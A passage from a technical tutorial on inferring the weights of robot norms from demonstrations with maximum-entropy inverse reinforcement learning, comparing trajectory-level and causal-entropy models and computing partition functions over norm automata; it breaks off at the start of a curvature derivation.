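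$Z$ must also be finite. Ziebart and colleagues note that it always is when trajectories have a maximum length or later costs are discounted. Otherwise $Z$ can diverge even if every step has a cost. For example, if the robot has two ways to spend each extra step, each at a cost of 0.5, lengthening the trajectories by one step multiplies their total contribution to $Z$ by $2e^{-0.5} \approx 1.21$ at $\beta = 1$, so the sum grows without limit. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some MDPs without a time limit, for every policy that ignores the time step, another such policy has higher entropy. A fixed maximum length ensures both that $Z$ is finite and that the entropy has a maximum.

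### When chance affects the outcome

The delivery robot's moves always succeed, but most environments involve chance. The simplest extension multiplies the exponential term by the probabilities of the transitions along the way:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v(\tau))}{Z} \prod_t P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This is the trajectory-level model. To justify it, Ziebart and colleagues imagined fixing the result of every possible action in advance. That makes the world deterministic, so the original formula applies, with a separate $Z$ for each possible set of results. Averaging over all these sets usually takes too much computation, so they assumed that chance has little effect on behavior and that $Z$ is the same in every case.

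The trajectory-level model goes wrong in a simple gamble. A demonstrator can accept a sure violation cost of 1 or take an even gamble between costs of 0 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the sure option contributes $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and the gamble contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} \approx 0.568$. The model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.607, even though both options have an expected cost of 1.

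Gambling and winning accounts for 0.534 of this 0.607. No demonstrator could win that often, since even one who always gambled would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that in this model an agent can incur a "log cost" to get the outcome it wants. Here the factor of one half adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the cost of winning, so the model treats a win as something the demonstrator can choose at a cost of 0.69, compared with 1 for the sure option.

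Dropping the assumption about $Z$ would fix only part of the problem. The demonstrator would then gamble with probability 0.731 when the gamble was going to win and 0.269 when it was going to lose. These average to a reasonable 0.5, but the demonstrator would still need to know the result in advance.

Agents do not know future states when they act, so in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) kept those states from influencing earlier actions. They replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty about each action given only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximizing ordinary entropy therefore favors actions with unpredictable results, whatever their costs.

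Maximizing causal entropy with the same average violation costs gives a policy that an observer can compute backwards from the last time step:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &= \beta \, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \, V(s') \\ V(s) &= -\ln \sum_a \exp(-Q(s,a)) \\ \pi(a \mid s) &= \exp(V(s) - Q(s,a)) \end{aligned}$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the expected weighted violation cost of the step, and $s$ includes any memory needed to evaluate the norms. $Q$ is the scaled cost of an action together with what follows it. $V$ is a "soft" minimum of $Q$ over the available actions, slightly lower than the lowest $Q$ if there are several good options. If $V$ were an ordinary minimum, the first two lines would be the usual equations for optimal planning.

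The model now accounts for chance through an expected value, outside the exponential. Both options in the gamble have $Q = 1$, so the agent chooses each with probability 0.5.

The difference can reverse a prediction when a rare outcome is very bad. In the broken-glass scenario, vacuuming has a cost of 200, while leaving the glass for a step has an expected cost of 5,001. If the episode lasts one step and $\beta = 1$, the causal-entropy model therefore predicts that the robot will vacuum. In the trajectory-level model, leaving the glass contributes at least $0.875 \, e^{-1} \approx 0.32$, from the cases where the human stays away and the only cost is 1 for the dirty floor. Vacuuming contributes only $e^{-200}$, so this model predicts with near certainty that the robot will leave the glass.

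The same error would distort the inferred weights. If the observer used the trajectory-level model and the robot vacuumed up the glass, a heavier weight on injuries would not help to explain that choice, because the weight does not appear in the term for the lucky outcome. Vacuuming would be the more likely choice only if damage mattered barely more than a dirty floor. In the even gamble, a demonstrator who takes each option half the time fits the trajectory-level model only if the norm's weight is zero. Any weight fits under the causal-entropy model, so the observer correctly learns nothing about the weight.

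Ziebart and colleagues also proved in 2010 that the causal-entropy model minimizes the worst-case prediction loss when states are revealed one at a time, a guarantee that their 2008 treatment of chance lacks. Their experiment supports the causal-entropy model less directly, because they did not compare it with the trajectory-level model. They recorded five imperfect attempts by a simulated helicopter to hover, inferred the costs and computed the best controller for them. By the original cost function, this controller was at least as good as the demonstrations, while one from an earlier method, maximum margin planning, did badly.

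Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models give identical probabilities in a deterministic environment with a known starting state. The delivery robot's figures are therefore the same under both. Scobee and Sastry use the trajectory-level formula, but acknowledge that it is exact only in deterministic environments and leave a causal-entropy version to future work.

### Choosing one action at a time

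Another model applies the Boltzmann formula to each action separately:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(-\beta \, Q^*(s,a))$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected weighted violation cost of taking action $a$ and then behaving optimally. This per-action model is easy to confuse with the causal-entropy model, and it also gives 0.5 for the gamble. However, the per-action model assumes that the demonstrator plans as though its later choices will be perfect, even though it makes errors at each of them. In the causal-entropy model, $V$ accounts for these errors.

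This makes the per-action probabilities depend on where the routes fork. Suppose route B branches off first and the robot later chooses between routes A and C. At the first fork, it compares B's cost of 3 with the lower of the other two costs, 4. If route A branches off first instead, the probabilities are different, even though the three routes and their costs are the same.

| Model at w = (3, 1), β = 1 | Route A | Route B | Route C |
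|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level or causal-entropy, wherever the routes fork | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 |
| Per-action, route B leaves first | 0.032 | 0.731 | 0.237 |
| Per-action, route A leaves first | 0.047 | 0.696 | 0.256 |

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues give a starker case with three equally good paths. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The per-action model gives 50 percent to the path that branches off alone and 25 percent to each of the two that separate later. Under the per-action model, the best policy may not even be the most probable one.

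They compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network was deterministic, so the trajectory-level and causal-entropy models were the same there. On 7,403 test trips, the trajectory-level model's most likely path covered 78.8 percent of the distance the driver took, against 77.3 percent for the per-action model. It also gave a typical trip nearly three times as much probability as the per-action model did. Some of its advantage in probability may come from their fitting it over a limited class of reasonably good paths.

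In the trajectory-level model, the probability of a route depends on how many similar alternatives there are. If the lawn had ten corners that the robot could clip, each with the vector (1, 1), the probability of route B would fall from 0.705 to 0.211, even though none of the alternatives had become better. The per-action model would keep it at 0.731 if route B split off before the others. An observer therefore has to decide whether to count ten nearly identical shortcuts as ten options or as one.

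### The demonstrator's task

So far, the exponent has contained only violation costs. If a demonstrator also cares about something else, an observer using this model will attribute the effects of that concern to the norms. Suppose a robot gives no weight to keeping off the grass, but each step on grass drains its battery by an amount it values at 1. It will behave exactly like a robot with $w_1 = 1$ that gives no weight to its battery. An observer who leaves the battery out of the model will interpret every detour around the lawn as respect for the norm.

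The omission can also make a weight look too small. Suppose there is no deadline, so that only the grass norm applies, with $w_1 = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, and each step of travel costs 0.5 in battery charge. Routes A, B and C take 3, 7 and 5 steps, so their total costs are 7.5, 3.5 and 5.5. An observer who ignored travel would find that $w_1 = 2$ fits the robot's choices perfectly, because the observer would not count the extra steps the robot is willing to take to avoid the grass.

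The remedy is to put a task reward $R(\tau)$ beside the violation cost:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, [R(\tau) - w \cdot v(\tau)])}{Z}$$

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) use this structure, learning a penalty to subtract from a known task reward. In their grid worlds, the reward is −4 for a horizontal or vertical move, +10 for reaching the goal and −50 for breaking a constraint. Leaving chance aside, avoiding one violation is therefore worth up to twelve extra horizontal or vertical moves. A known task reward also gives the weights a unit, because each weight then measures how much task reward a demonstrator would give up to avoid one unit of violation.

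Scobee and Sastry show how a task reward prevents false inferences. In their simulated grid world, agents traveled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one of the real constraints forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method did not infer this constraint, because an agent with that destination would almost never make such a move. In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle. The researchers first learned a distance-based reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain how the paths changed. The method found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as blocked.

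Few observers have recordings of the same people with the norm absent. Sometimes a norm can express the task instead. The delivery robot's deadline does this, because a robot that never set out would be late at every step, and so does the vacuum robot's norm of keeping the rooms clean. The exponent must include everything that affects the demonstrator's choices, whether as reward or as violation cost.

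### One specification or hard constraints

Two related models also use maximum entropy and logical rules, but neither has weights of this kind. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, look for the single specification that a demonstrator is trying to satisfy. Their exponent contains only a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the trajectory satisfies the specification. Let $\bar{\varphi}$ be the demonstrator's success rate, and let $\tilde{\varphi}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}(\tau)$ be the success rate and the probability of the trajectory under random actions. Then

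$$P(\tau) = P_{\text{rand}}(\tau) \times \begin{cases} \bar{\varphi} / \tilde{\varphi} & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies the specification} \\ (1 - \bar{\varphi}) / (1 - \tilde{\varphi}) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

All successes thus share one factor and all failures share another. If random actions lead to each of the three delivery routes equally often, the specification "keep off the grass" assigns probability 0.6 to route B and 0.2 each to routes A and C, so the model cannot represent the robot's preference for clipping a corner over crossing the whole lawn. The specification "be on time" does worse, because the robot was on time on one trip in ten and random choice would be on time on one in three. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance, so they would rule this specification out. Joining the two specifications with "and"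 does not help, because no route satisfies both. With weights, the observer can conclude that the robot gives some weight to the deadline but more to the grass.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid weighted sums because small changes in the environment can make them lead to unintended behavior. In one of their examples, a standard algorithm learned a reward that led an agent to a charging tile without touching lava. After they removed one charging tile, the same reward led the agent through the lava. Weighted violation costs carry the same risk, since any finite cost can be outweighed when the alternatives get worse. A Boolean specification rules out such tradeoffs, which is an advantage when the demonstrator has a single task that it can complete.

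Scobee and Sastry's model imposes hard constraints by multiplying the exponential of the task reward by an indicator that is 0 if a trajectory breaks any constraint and 1 otherwise. A single demonstration that breaks a proposed constraint therefore gives the whole data set a likelihood of zero, which rules the constraint out. Among the remaining constraints, the method ranks highest those that forbid the trajectories that would otherwise be most probable under the model.

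For the delivery robot, the one trip by route A rules out "never drive on the grass", and any trip by route B rules out "never be late", so neither norm can be a constraint given the ten trips. The weighted model gives these violations nonzero probability. At weights of (3, 1) and $\beta = 1$, it predicts that the robot will cross the lawn on about one trip in 28. Scobee and Sastry see the requirement of perfect obedience as a limitation and suggest relaxing it, which Glazier and colleagues do with finite penalties.

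Even when demonstrators obey every norm, the inference can be wrong. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues infer constraints together with the preferences of different demonstrators in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). They tested their method on 20 trajectories from two simulated experts, one of whom preferred grass and the other rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked harmless tiles that neither expert had happened to visit.

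Scobee and Sastry argue that hard constraints are better than penalties for requirements such as not hitting pedestrians. If a norm has a finite weight, breaking it becomes the better choice once the alternative is bad enough. With weights of (3, 1), clipping the corner of the lawn has a violation cost of 4, so if the paved path made the delivery robot ten steps late, it would drive on the grass on almost every trip. That is acceptable for grass, but a designer might not want any number of late parcels to justify hitting someone.

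## Computing the partition function over the product automaton

The delivery robot's partition function has only three terms, one for each route. A robot that chooses among four moves at each of 30 time steps has 4³⁰ trajectories, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years to compute Z, and the observer must recompute Z for every set of weights it tries.

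Nearly all of that work is repetition. If two trajectories reach the same place at the same time, with every norm's automaton in the same state, the same continuations are open to both, at the same costs. The observer can sum over those continuations once and use the result for both.

### The backward recursion

Let $x = (s, q_1, \ldots, q_n)$ be a joint state of the product automaton, and suppose for now that moves always succeed and that each step from $x$ has a definite weighted violation cost $c(x,a)$. Let $Z_t(x)$ be the sum of the exponential terms over all ways to continue from $x$ at time $t$ until the final time $T$. Then

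$$Z_T(x) = 1, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_a \exp(-\beta \, c(x,a)) \; Z_{t+1}(x')$$

where $x'$ is the joint state that action $a$ leads to. The recursion works because the exponential of a sum of costs is a product of exponentials. All trajectories that begin with the same step share that step's factor, so it can come out in front of the sum over the rest. Working backward from $T$, the observer reaches time 0, where the value at the starting state is $Z$. With 1,000 joint states, four moves and 30 time steps, this takes 120,000 multiplications.

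We can also use the same numbers to predict behavior step by step. The probability of action $a$ in state $x$ at time $t$ is that action's term in the sum divided by $Z_t(x)$.

When actions have uncertain results, the two models from the previous section average over the next state differently. The trajectory-level model replaces $Z_{t+1}(x')$ with its ordinary average, $\sum_{x'} P(x,a,x') Z_{t+1}(x')$. The causal-entropy model uses the geometric mean, $\exp\left(\sum_{x'} P(x,a,x') \log Z_{t+1}(x')\right)$. In the even gamble from that section, only the geometric mean equals the term for the sure cost.

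Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, compared the two models on a robot that slipped and failed at its task of reaching a yellow tile without touching a red one. From this one failed attempt, the causal-entropy model gave the correct task more than three times the likelihood of either reaching yellow alone or avoiding red alone. The trajectory-level model ranked the correct task last by a tiny margin.

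Large weights cause a numerical problem. With a weight of 40,000 on injuries and $\beta = 1$, one injury contributes a factor of $e^{-40{,}000}$, which an ordinary computer rounds to zero. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by storing logarithms and using the identity

$$\ln \sum_i e^{x_i} = m + \ln \sum_i e^{x_i - m}, \qquad m = \max_i x_i$$

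They also found that the algorithms Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the expected visit counts needed for fitting, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their method computes these counts exactly, using a backward and a forward recursion. They compared the methods on a slippery 16-state grid with 50 demonstrations, measuring how much value an agent loses, summed over states, by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one. The loss was 55 with the exact method and 634 and 597 with the older ones. The grid is only one small environment, but the exact method also predicted taxi routes better than the 2008 algorithm.

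### From the sum to the minimum

As $\beta$ grows, the lowest-cost continuation dominates the sum. The quantity $-\tfrac{1}{\beta} \ln Z_t(x)$ then approaches the lowest cost of continuing from $x$, and the recursion turns into

$$V_t(x) = \min_a \left[ c(x,a) + V_{t+1}(x') \right]$$

This is minimum-violation planning. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note the same relation in terms of reward, where a soft maximum becomes an ordinary one.

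For the delivery robot with weights of (3, 1), route B has the lowest cost, 3. The value of $-\tfrac{1}{\beta} \ln Z$ is 1.79 at $\beta = 0.5$, 2.65 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.999 at $\beta = 5$. With $k$ trajectories, this value is never more than $\ln k / \beta$ below the lowest cost.

A planner and an observer can therefore run almost the same program. In a deterministic environment, the trajectory with the lowest violation cost is also the most probable one. Because violation costs are never negative, a standard shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find it. Snoswell and colleagues make the same point about rewards that are never positive.

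### A three-step example

Suppose a robot takes three steps, each on the road or on the grass. The norm G (onGrass → X ¬onGrass) forbids two grass steps in a row. Each grass step that directly follows another has a violation cost of 1. Let $\beta w = \ln 4$, so that each such step multiplies the trajectory's term in the partition function by $e^{-\ln 4} = 1/4$.

The only history that matters is whether the last step was on grass. The factors for one step form a two-by-two table, which physicists call a transfer matrix:

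$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the last step and the columns for the next one, with road first and grass second. The recursion gives these sums:

| Steps still to take | Last step on road | Last step on grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 | 2 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 2.3125 |

The first step follows nothing, so it carries no penalty, and $Z = 3.25 + 2.3125 = 5.5625$.

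There are only eight sequences, so listing them all can confirm this. Five obey the norm and contribute 1 each: road-road-road, road-road-grass, road-grass-road, grass-road-road and grass-road-grass. Road-grass-grass and grass-grass-road contribute 1/4 each, and grass-grass-grass contributes 1/16. The total is 5 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 5.5625, so the probability of full compliance under the model is 5/5.5625 = 0.899.

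The recursion can also produce the 5 without listing the sequences, if we set the 0.25 in the matrix to zero. This removes every sequence that breaks the norm, so the same three rounds of addition count only the sequences that comply.

### Counting one trajectory many times

The example used a matrix in which each step has a single cost. The product that Kasenberg and Scheutz built for planning instead offers a choice at every step between keeping and suspending each norm. Running the recursion on that product and summing over all the joint actions gives the wrong partition function, because many series of keep-or-suspend choices belong to the same trajectory, and the sum counts the trajectory once for each of them.

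The trajectory road-road-road never breaks the norm, so the robot has no reason to suspend it. The product automaton still allows the robot to do so, with a violation cost. Each step therefore contributes 1 for keeping the norm plus 1/4 for suspending it, and the whole trajectory contributes (5/4)³ = 125/64 to the partition function instead of 1.

For grass-grass-grass, the automaton accepts any series of choices that keeps the norm in force on at most one step. Three series keep it in force once and contribute 1/16 each, and one suspends it throughout and contributes 1/64, for a total of 13/64. The odds of grass-grass-grass against road-road-road are therefore 13/125, or 0.104, when they should be 1/16, or 0.0625.

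The table gives the effect on all eight sequences, with R for road and G for grass.

| Sequence | Correct term | Correct probability | Sum over suspension choices | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR, RRG, RGR, GRR (each) | 1 | 0.180 | 125/64 | 0.176 |
| GRG | 1 | 0.180 | 109/64 | 0.153 |
| RGG, GGR (each) | 1/4 | 0.045 | 45/64 | 0.063 |
| GGG | 1/16 | 0.011 | 13/64 | 0.018 |

The predicted probability of full compliance falls from 0.899 to 0.855. The sum also gives different probabilities to sequences that obey the norm equally well. For example, GRG loses probability because suspending its road step would put the two grass steps next to each other.

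An observer who made this mistake would also infer the wrong weight. If the demonstrator's true odds were 1/16, fitting the faulty sum to them would give $\beta w \approx 1.72$ instead of 1.39, which is 24 percent too high.

Planning does not have this problem, because the minimum of several copies of the same cost is still that cost. Changing "min" to "sum" to turn a correct planner into an observer can therefore introduce the error. Raising $\beta$ doesn't fully remove it. GGG has three series of choices tied for the lowest cost, so its odds against RRR remain three times too high however large $\beta$ becomes.

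It is more sensible to treat suspension as a way of computing the violation cost than as a real mental act that the observer cannot see. If suspensions were hidden acts, summing over them would be correct, but the demonstrator would have to suspend norms on steps where nothing threatens them. The model would also make GGG half as likely as RRR at $\beta = 0$, where choice should be completely random, because four series of choices fit GGG and eight fit RRR.

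### Taking the minimum first

The correct sum finds the lowest-cost series of choices for each trajectory and only then adds up the trajectories:

$$Z = \sum_\tau \exp\left(-\beta \min_{\text{choices}} \text{cost}(\tau, \text{choices})\right)$$

For a single observed trajectory, the running list described earlier, which holds the lowest cost for each automaton state, gives the minimum. To sum over all trajectories at once, the recursion has to carry the whole list as part of its state, because which entry ends up lowest depends on later steps.

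At each step, the observer can subtract the smallest entry from every entry in the list and count it as the cost of that step. Each entry is then the extra cost of one reading of the past relative to the lowest-cost reading. If two trajectories reach the same environment state with the same list, the observer can compute the sum over their continuations once and use it for both.

In automata theory terms, this procedure determinizes a min-plus weighted automaton, which adds up the costs along each run and assigns each trajectory the minimum total over its runs. A deterministic automaton has only one run for each trajectory, so summing over runs counts each trajectory once.

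The procedure never finishes even for the norm against two grass steps in a row. After a grass step and a road step, the lowest-cost reading keeps both steps, and the automaton's state records the road step as the last one. Another reading suspends the road step at a cost of 1, which leaves the grass step as the last one recorded. The cost of that reading rises by 1 with each further road step, so the lists never repeat, and the procedure stops only when they do.

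The solution is to discard the second reading. An automaton state that records a road step accepts every continuation that a state recording a grass step accepts, so the second reading, which has a higher violation cost and allows fewer continuations, can never have the lowest total cost. This leaves two lists, one for "last step on road" and one for "last step on grass", and the costs of moving between them are those in the transfer matrix.

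Pruning does not always work. Consider the norm "stay on the left path for the whole trip or on the right path for the whole trip", written as G onLeft ∨ G onRight. If the robot is always on one of the two, the violation cost is the number of steps on the path it used less. Suppose it has taken $n$ steps on the left. The next $n$ steps on the right each add 1 to the violation cost, and any further ones add nothing. A deterministic automaton would need a different state for each $n$, and since $n$ has no upper limit, no finite number of states is enough.

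Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025), in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, proved that an algorithm can always decide whether a min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which had long been an open question. An earlier algorithm by Mohri covered unambiguous automata, which have at most one accepting run per input, but suspension creates many accepting runs per input. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (2026) later gave a bound on the problem's complexity.

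Determinizing the automata would also let an observer check whether two ways of writing a norm imply the same violation costs. As Almagor and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in general whether two min-plus automata assign the same costs to every input, but an algorithm can do so for deterministic ones.

These results concern inputs of any length. If every trip lasts at most $T$ steps and costs are undiscounted, each leftover is either a whole number from 0 to $T$ or a mark for an unreachable state, so an automaton with $m$ states has at most $(T+2)^m$ lists. For three states and 30 steps, that is 32,768, although most norms should need far fewer. A norm like the one about the two paths therefore makes the computation larger on a fixed horizon, but not impossible. Discounting makes merging harder, because the leftovers become sums of different powers of $\gamma$ and seldom coincide.

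The observer can determinize each norm separately, with a violation cost of 1 per suspension, and multiply by the weights afterward, because each norm's violation cost is minimized separately. The observer therefore only has to determinize the norms once, before trying out weights.

### Trips without a fixed end

The recursion starts from the last time step, so it requires a finite horizon. If the trip can go on forever, there are infinitely many trajectories, and the plain sum over them is not defined.

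Z is infinite even with discounting. With one norm, the discounted violation cost is at most $w/(1-\gamma)$, so each of the infinitely many trajectories adds at least $\exp(-\beta w/(1-\gamma))$ to Z. Ziebart and colleagues' statement that discounting keeps Z finite therefore cannot hold for a plain sum over infinite trajectories. Discounting makes Z grow faster as trajectories get longer. In the road-and-grass example, each extra step eventually multiplies Z by about 1.69 without discounting. With discounting, the penalty on later grass steps fades and the multiplier approaches 2, as if there were no norm.

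Predictions can converge even when Z does not, because they depend only on ratios. In the undiscounted example, the probability that a robot on the grass stays there for another step approaches 0.148 as the remaining trip gets longer.

Another approach replaces the sum with an average over the trajectories of an agent that acts at random. For the three-step trip, this divides Z by 8 and gives 0.695. No probability changes, because the correction is the same for every trajectory. With discounted costs, the average always lies between $\exp(-\beta w/(1-\gamma))$ and 1, so it remains meaningful for infinite trips. Snoswell and colleagues justify this version by showing that the maximum-entropy model is the distribution closest to a reference distribution among those that match the observed averages. A randomly acting agent can serve as the reference, but that choice becomes part of the model.

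The discounted average still has an odd consequence. It satisfies a recursion in which $\beta$ shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at every step, so the model predicts a demonstrator who gets steadily more careless. The causal-entropy recursion avoids this if the observer discounts the value of the next state instead:

$$V(x) = -\ln \sum_a \exp\left(-\beta \, c(x,a) - \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x,a,x') \, V(x')\right)$$

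This equation has a single solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. The solution describes a demonstrator who is equally careful at every step. This model differs from the trajectory-level formula, even in a deterministic environment, because it discounts the demonstrator's future randomness as well as the future costs.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assume that discounting represents a constant chance that the episode ends at each step. The observer can then stop the calculation at a horizon that the episode is unlikely to outlast. If the chance of ending is 0.01 per step, the episode has a 99 percent probability of ending within 459 steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave specifications over infinite time to future work. For maximum-entropy models without a time limit, Savas and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether the maximum entropy of an MDP is finite, infinite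 or unbounded, which determines whether any policy attains it.

On a finite trip, a norm such as F delivered is not violated at any particular step, so the observer has to assign a cost to ending the trip without a delivery. The starting value $Z_T(x)$ is then the exponential of the negative scaled cost, instead of 1.

The observer must also decide whether to include shorter trips in the sum. Snoswell and colleagues include every length up to a maximum. For the road-and-grass robot, that gives 2 + 3.25 + 5.5625 = 10.8125, so the robot takes all three steps with a probability of only 0.514. Including shorter trips is right if the robot could stop whenever it liked. If it had to take three steps, including them would wrongly treat stopping early as a way it could have avoided violations.

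Including all lengths also takes longer, because a basic version of the algorithm repeats the backward pass for each length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this repetition by adding a cost-free state where finished trips stay until the longest one ends. The run time then grows in proportion to the maximum length instead of its square. In their tests, this made the program about 10 times faster on a 4-by-4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8-by-8 grid.

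### The size of the product

The recursion is fast relative to the number of joint states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of norms. The following figures are for an environment with 100 states and a three-state automaton for each norm.

| Norms | Product states | Suspension choices at each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 32 |
| 10 | 5,904,900 | 1,024 |
| 15 | about 1.4 billion | 32,768 |

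With ten norms and four moves, the product automaton with suspension choices has about 24 billion state-action pairs. The observer would have to go through all of them at every time step, and again for each new set of weights. If the norms can be determinized without adding states, the suspension choices disappear, leaving about 24 million pairs.

The ten-norm product has a large but manageable number of states. Snoswell and colleagues took about eight hours on a 24-core machine to fit their model to taxi trips in Porto, using a road network with 292,604 states. The ten-norm product has about 20 times as many states, and adding five more norms would multiply its size by 243.

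No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case. The specification model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues requires computing the probability that random actions satisfy a specification. This probability is a simpler quantity than Z, but computing it is still #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Practical methods therefore rely on the structure of the particular problem or approximate the result.

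### Leaving out norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to find the norms likely to be relevant in a given situation. Dropping five of the ten norms would cut the product from 5.9 million states to 24,300.

This loses no accuracy for a norm that has the same violation cost on every possible trajectory. Such a norm multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the observer divides by Z. An example is a rule about elevators when the robot works in a building that has none.

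The observer must treat a norm as relevant if the demonstrator could have violated it, even if it never did. Suppose a robot makes a hundred trips and never drives on the grass, although crossing the lawn is always the shortest way. Those hundred detours are the best evidence of the grass norm's weight.

### Decision diagrams

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reduce the size of the problem without approximating the sum. They represent the full tree of decisions and chance events as a decision diagram, which merges branches that are identical from some point on and omits any decision that makes no difference to whether the robot satisfies the specification. An omitted yes-or-no decision still doubles the number of trajectories, so the recursion adds $\ln 2$ for each one it skips. The program builds the diagram by combining smaller ones, so it never has to construct the full tree.

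The test used an 8-by-8 grid, ten time steps and a robot that slips with probability 1/32. The full task was to reach a charging tile, avoid lava and, if wet, dry off before charging. The diagram for this task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. An explicit product with a time counter would need 2,560 entries for every state of the specification's automaton. The other specifications tested had between 1 and 1,913 nodes, and a longer specification did not always have a larger diagram. In earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, similar diagrams gave exact satisfaction probabilities in 0.4 seconds on average.

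Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the diagram grows at most linearly with the number of time steps. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since the ordinary product with a time counter also grows linearly. The diagram's advantage comes from merging and skipping, and depends on how much symmetry the problem has.

The saving from merging identical branches may also be smaller for weighted norms. The diagrams in the published experiments end in a yes or a no, so many branches are identical. With violation costs, two branches match only if they lead to the same costs for every norm. Ten norms that can each be broken between zero and ten times have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible violation vectors. Putting the costs on the steps instead of at the end would allow more merging, but the published experiments do not test this.

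### Sampling

An observer can also estimate Z by drawing trajectories at random, computing each one's violation cost, averaging the exponential terms and multiplying by the total number of trajectories. The observer finds the lowest-cost suspensions for each trajectory before summing, so this method cannot count a trajectory twice. It also doesn't require building the product of all the norms' automata, because the observer can run each automaton separately along the sampled trajectory.

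Estimating Z from random trajectories is difficult because they rarely obey norms. Suppose a trip has 30 steps, each equally likely to be on the road or the grass, and the norm is to keep off the grass. Only one of the roughly billion possible trajectories complies. If the weight is large, that trajectory contributes nearly all of Z, yet a random sample of a million has only about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

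Error in a sampled estimate of Z can ruin the inference. If every sampled trajectory breaks the norm, the estimate falls toward zero as the norm's weight increases. The numerator of the likelihood stays at 1 for a demonstrator who stayed on the road, so the estimated likelihood rises without limit and the fitting procedure keeps raising the weight, however weak the real evidence is.

Importance sampling reduces this problem by drawing trajectories from a policy that resembles the demonstrator's and correcting for how often that policy produces each one. Snoswell and colleagues describe a version that learns from sampled trajectories without a model of the environment. They warn that it may favor shorter demonstrations, which receive larger corrections, and leave a full comparison with their exact algorithm to future work.

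## Fitting the weights by gradient ascent

Once the observer can compute the partition function, it can score any set of weights by how probable they make the demonstrator's trajectories. Gradient ascent starts from initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises this score fastest. Here β stays at 1, which only sets the scale of the weights.

Suppose the observer has $n$ trajectories with mean violation vector $\bar{v}$. The mean log-likelihood is

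$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln P(\tau_k) = -w \cdot \bar{v} - \ln Z(w)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $w_i$ is $-\bar{v}_i$. The derivative of the second is

$$-\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_\tau v_i(\tau) \exp(-w \cdot v(\tau)) = E_w[v_i]$$

This sum multiplies each trajectory's violation cost by its probability, so it is the violation cost that the model expects for norm $i$. Together,

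$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = E_w[v_i] - \bar{v}_i$$

Gradient ascent raises a norm's weight when the demonstrator breaks the norm less than the model predicts, and lowers it when the demonstrator breaks the norm more. At the maximum, the expected and observed violation costs are equal for every norm with a positive weight.

Ziebart and colleagues give the same gradient with the opposite sign, because their weights multiply rewards instead of costs. A known task reward changes the probabilities in the expectation but not the formula. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the gradient also has this form in the causal-entropy model. With discounting, matching the averages no longer maximizes the ordinary likelihood. Gleave and Toyer restore the equivalence by replacing that likelihood with a "discounted likelihood", which is not a normalized probability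 distribution.

The expected violation cost in the gradient comes from $Z$, so an observer who treats $Z$ as a constant loses that term. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a non-negative cost for each change of state from recordings of real traffic, and writes the log-likelihood as minus the sum of these costs plus a constant. Taken literally, this formula is largest when every observed change of state has zero cost. For norms, the gradient would be $-\bar{v}_i$, which would drive the weight of every norm the demonstrator ever broke to zero. The planner's reported soft-violation rate of 0.0 percent does not show that the costs are right, because the planner enforces the same learned limit that defines a violation.

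### Why there are no false peaks

Differentiating again gives the curvature of the log-likelihood:

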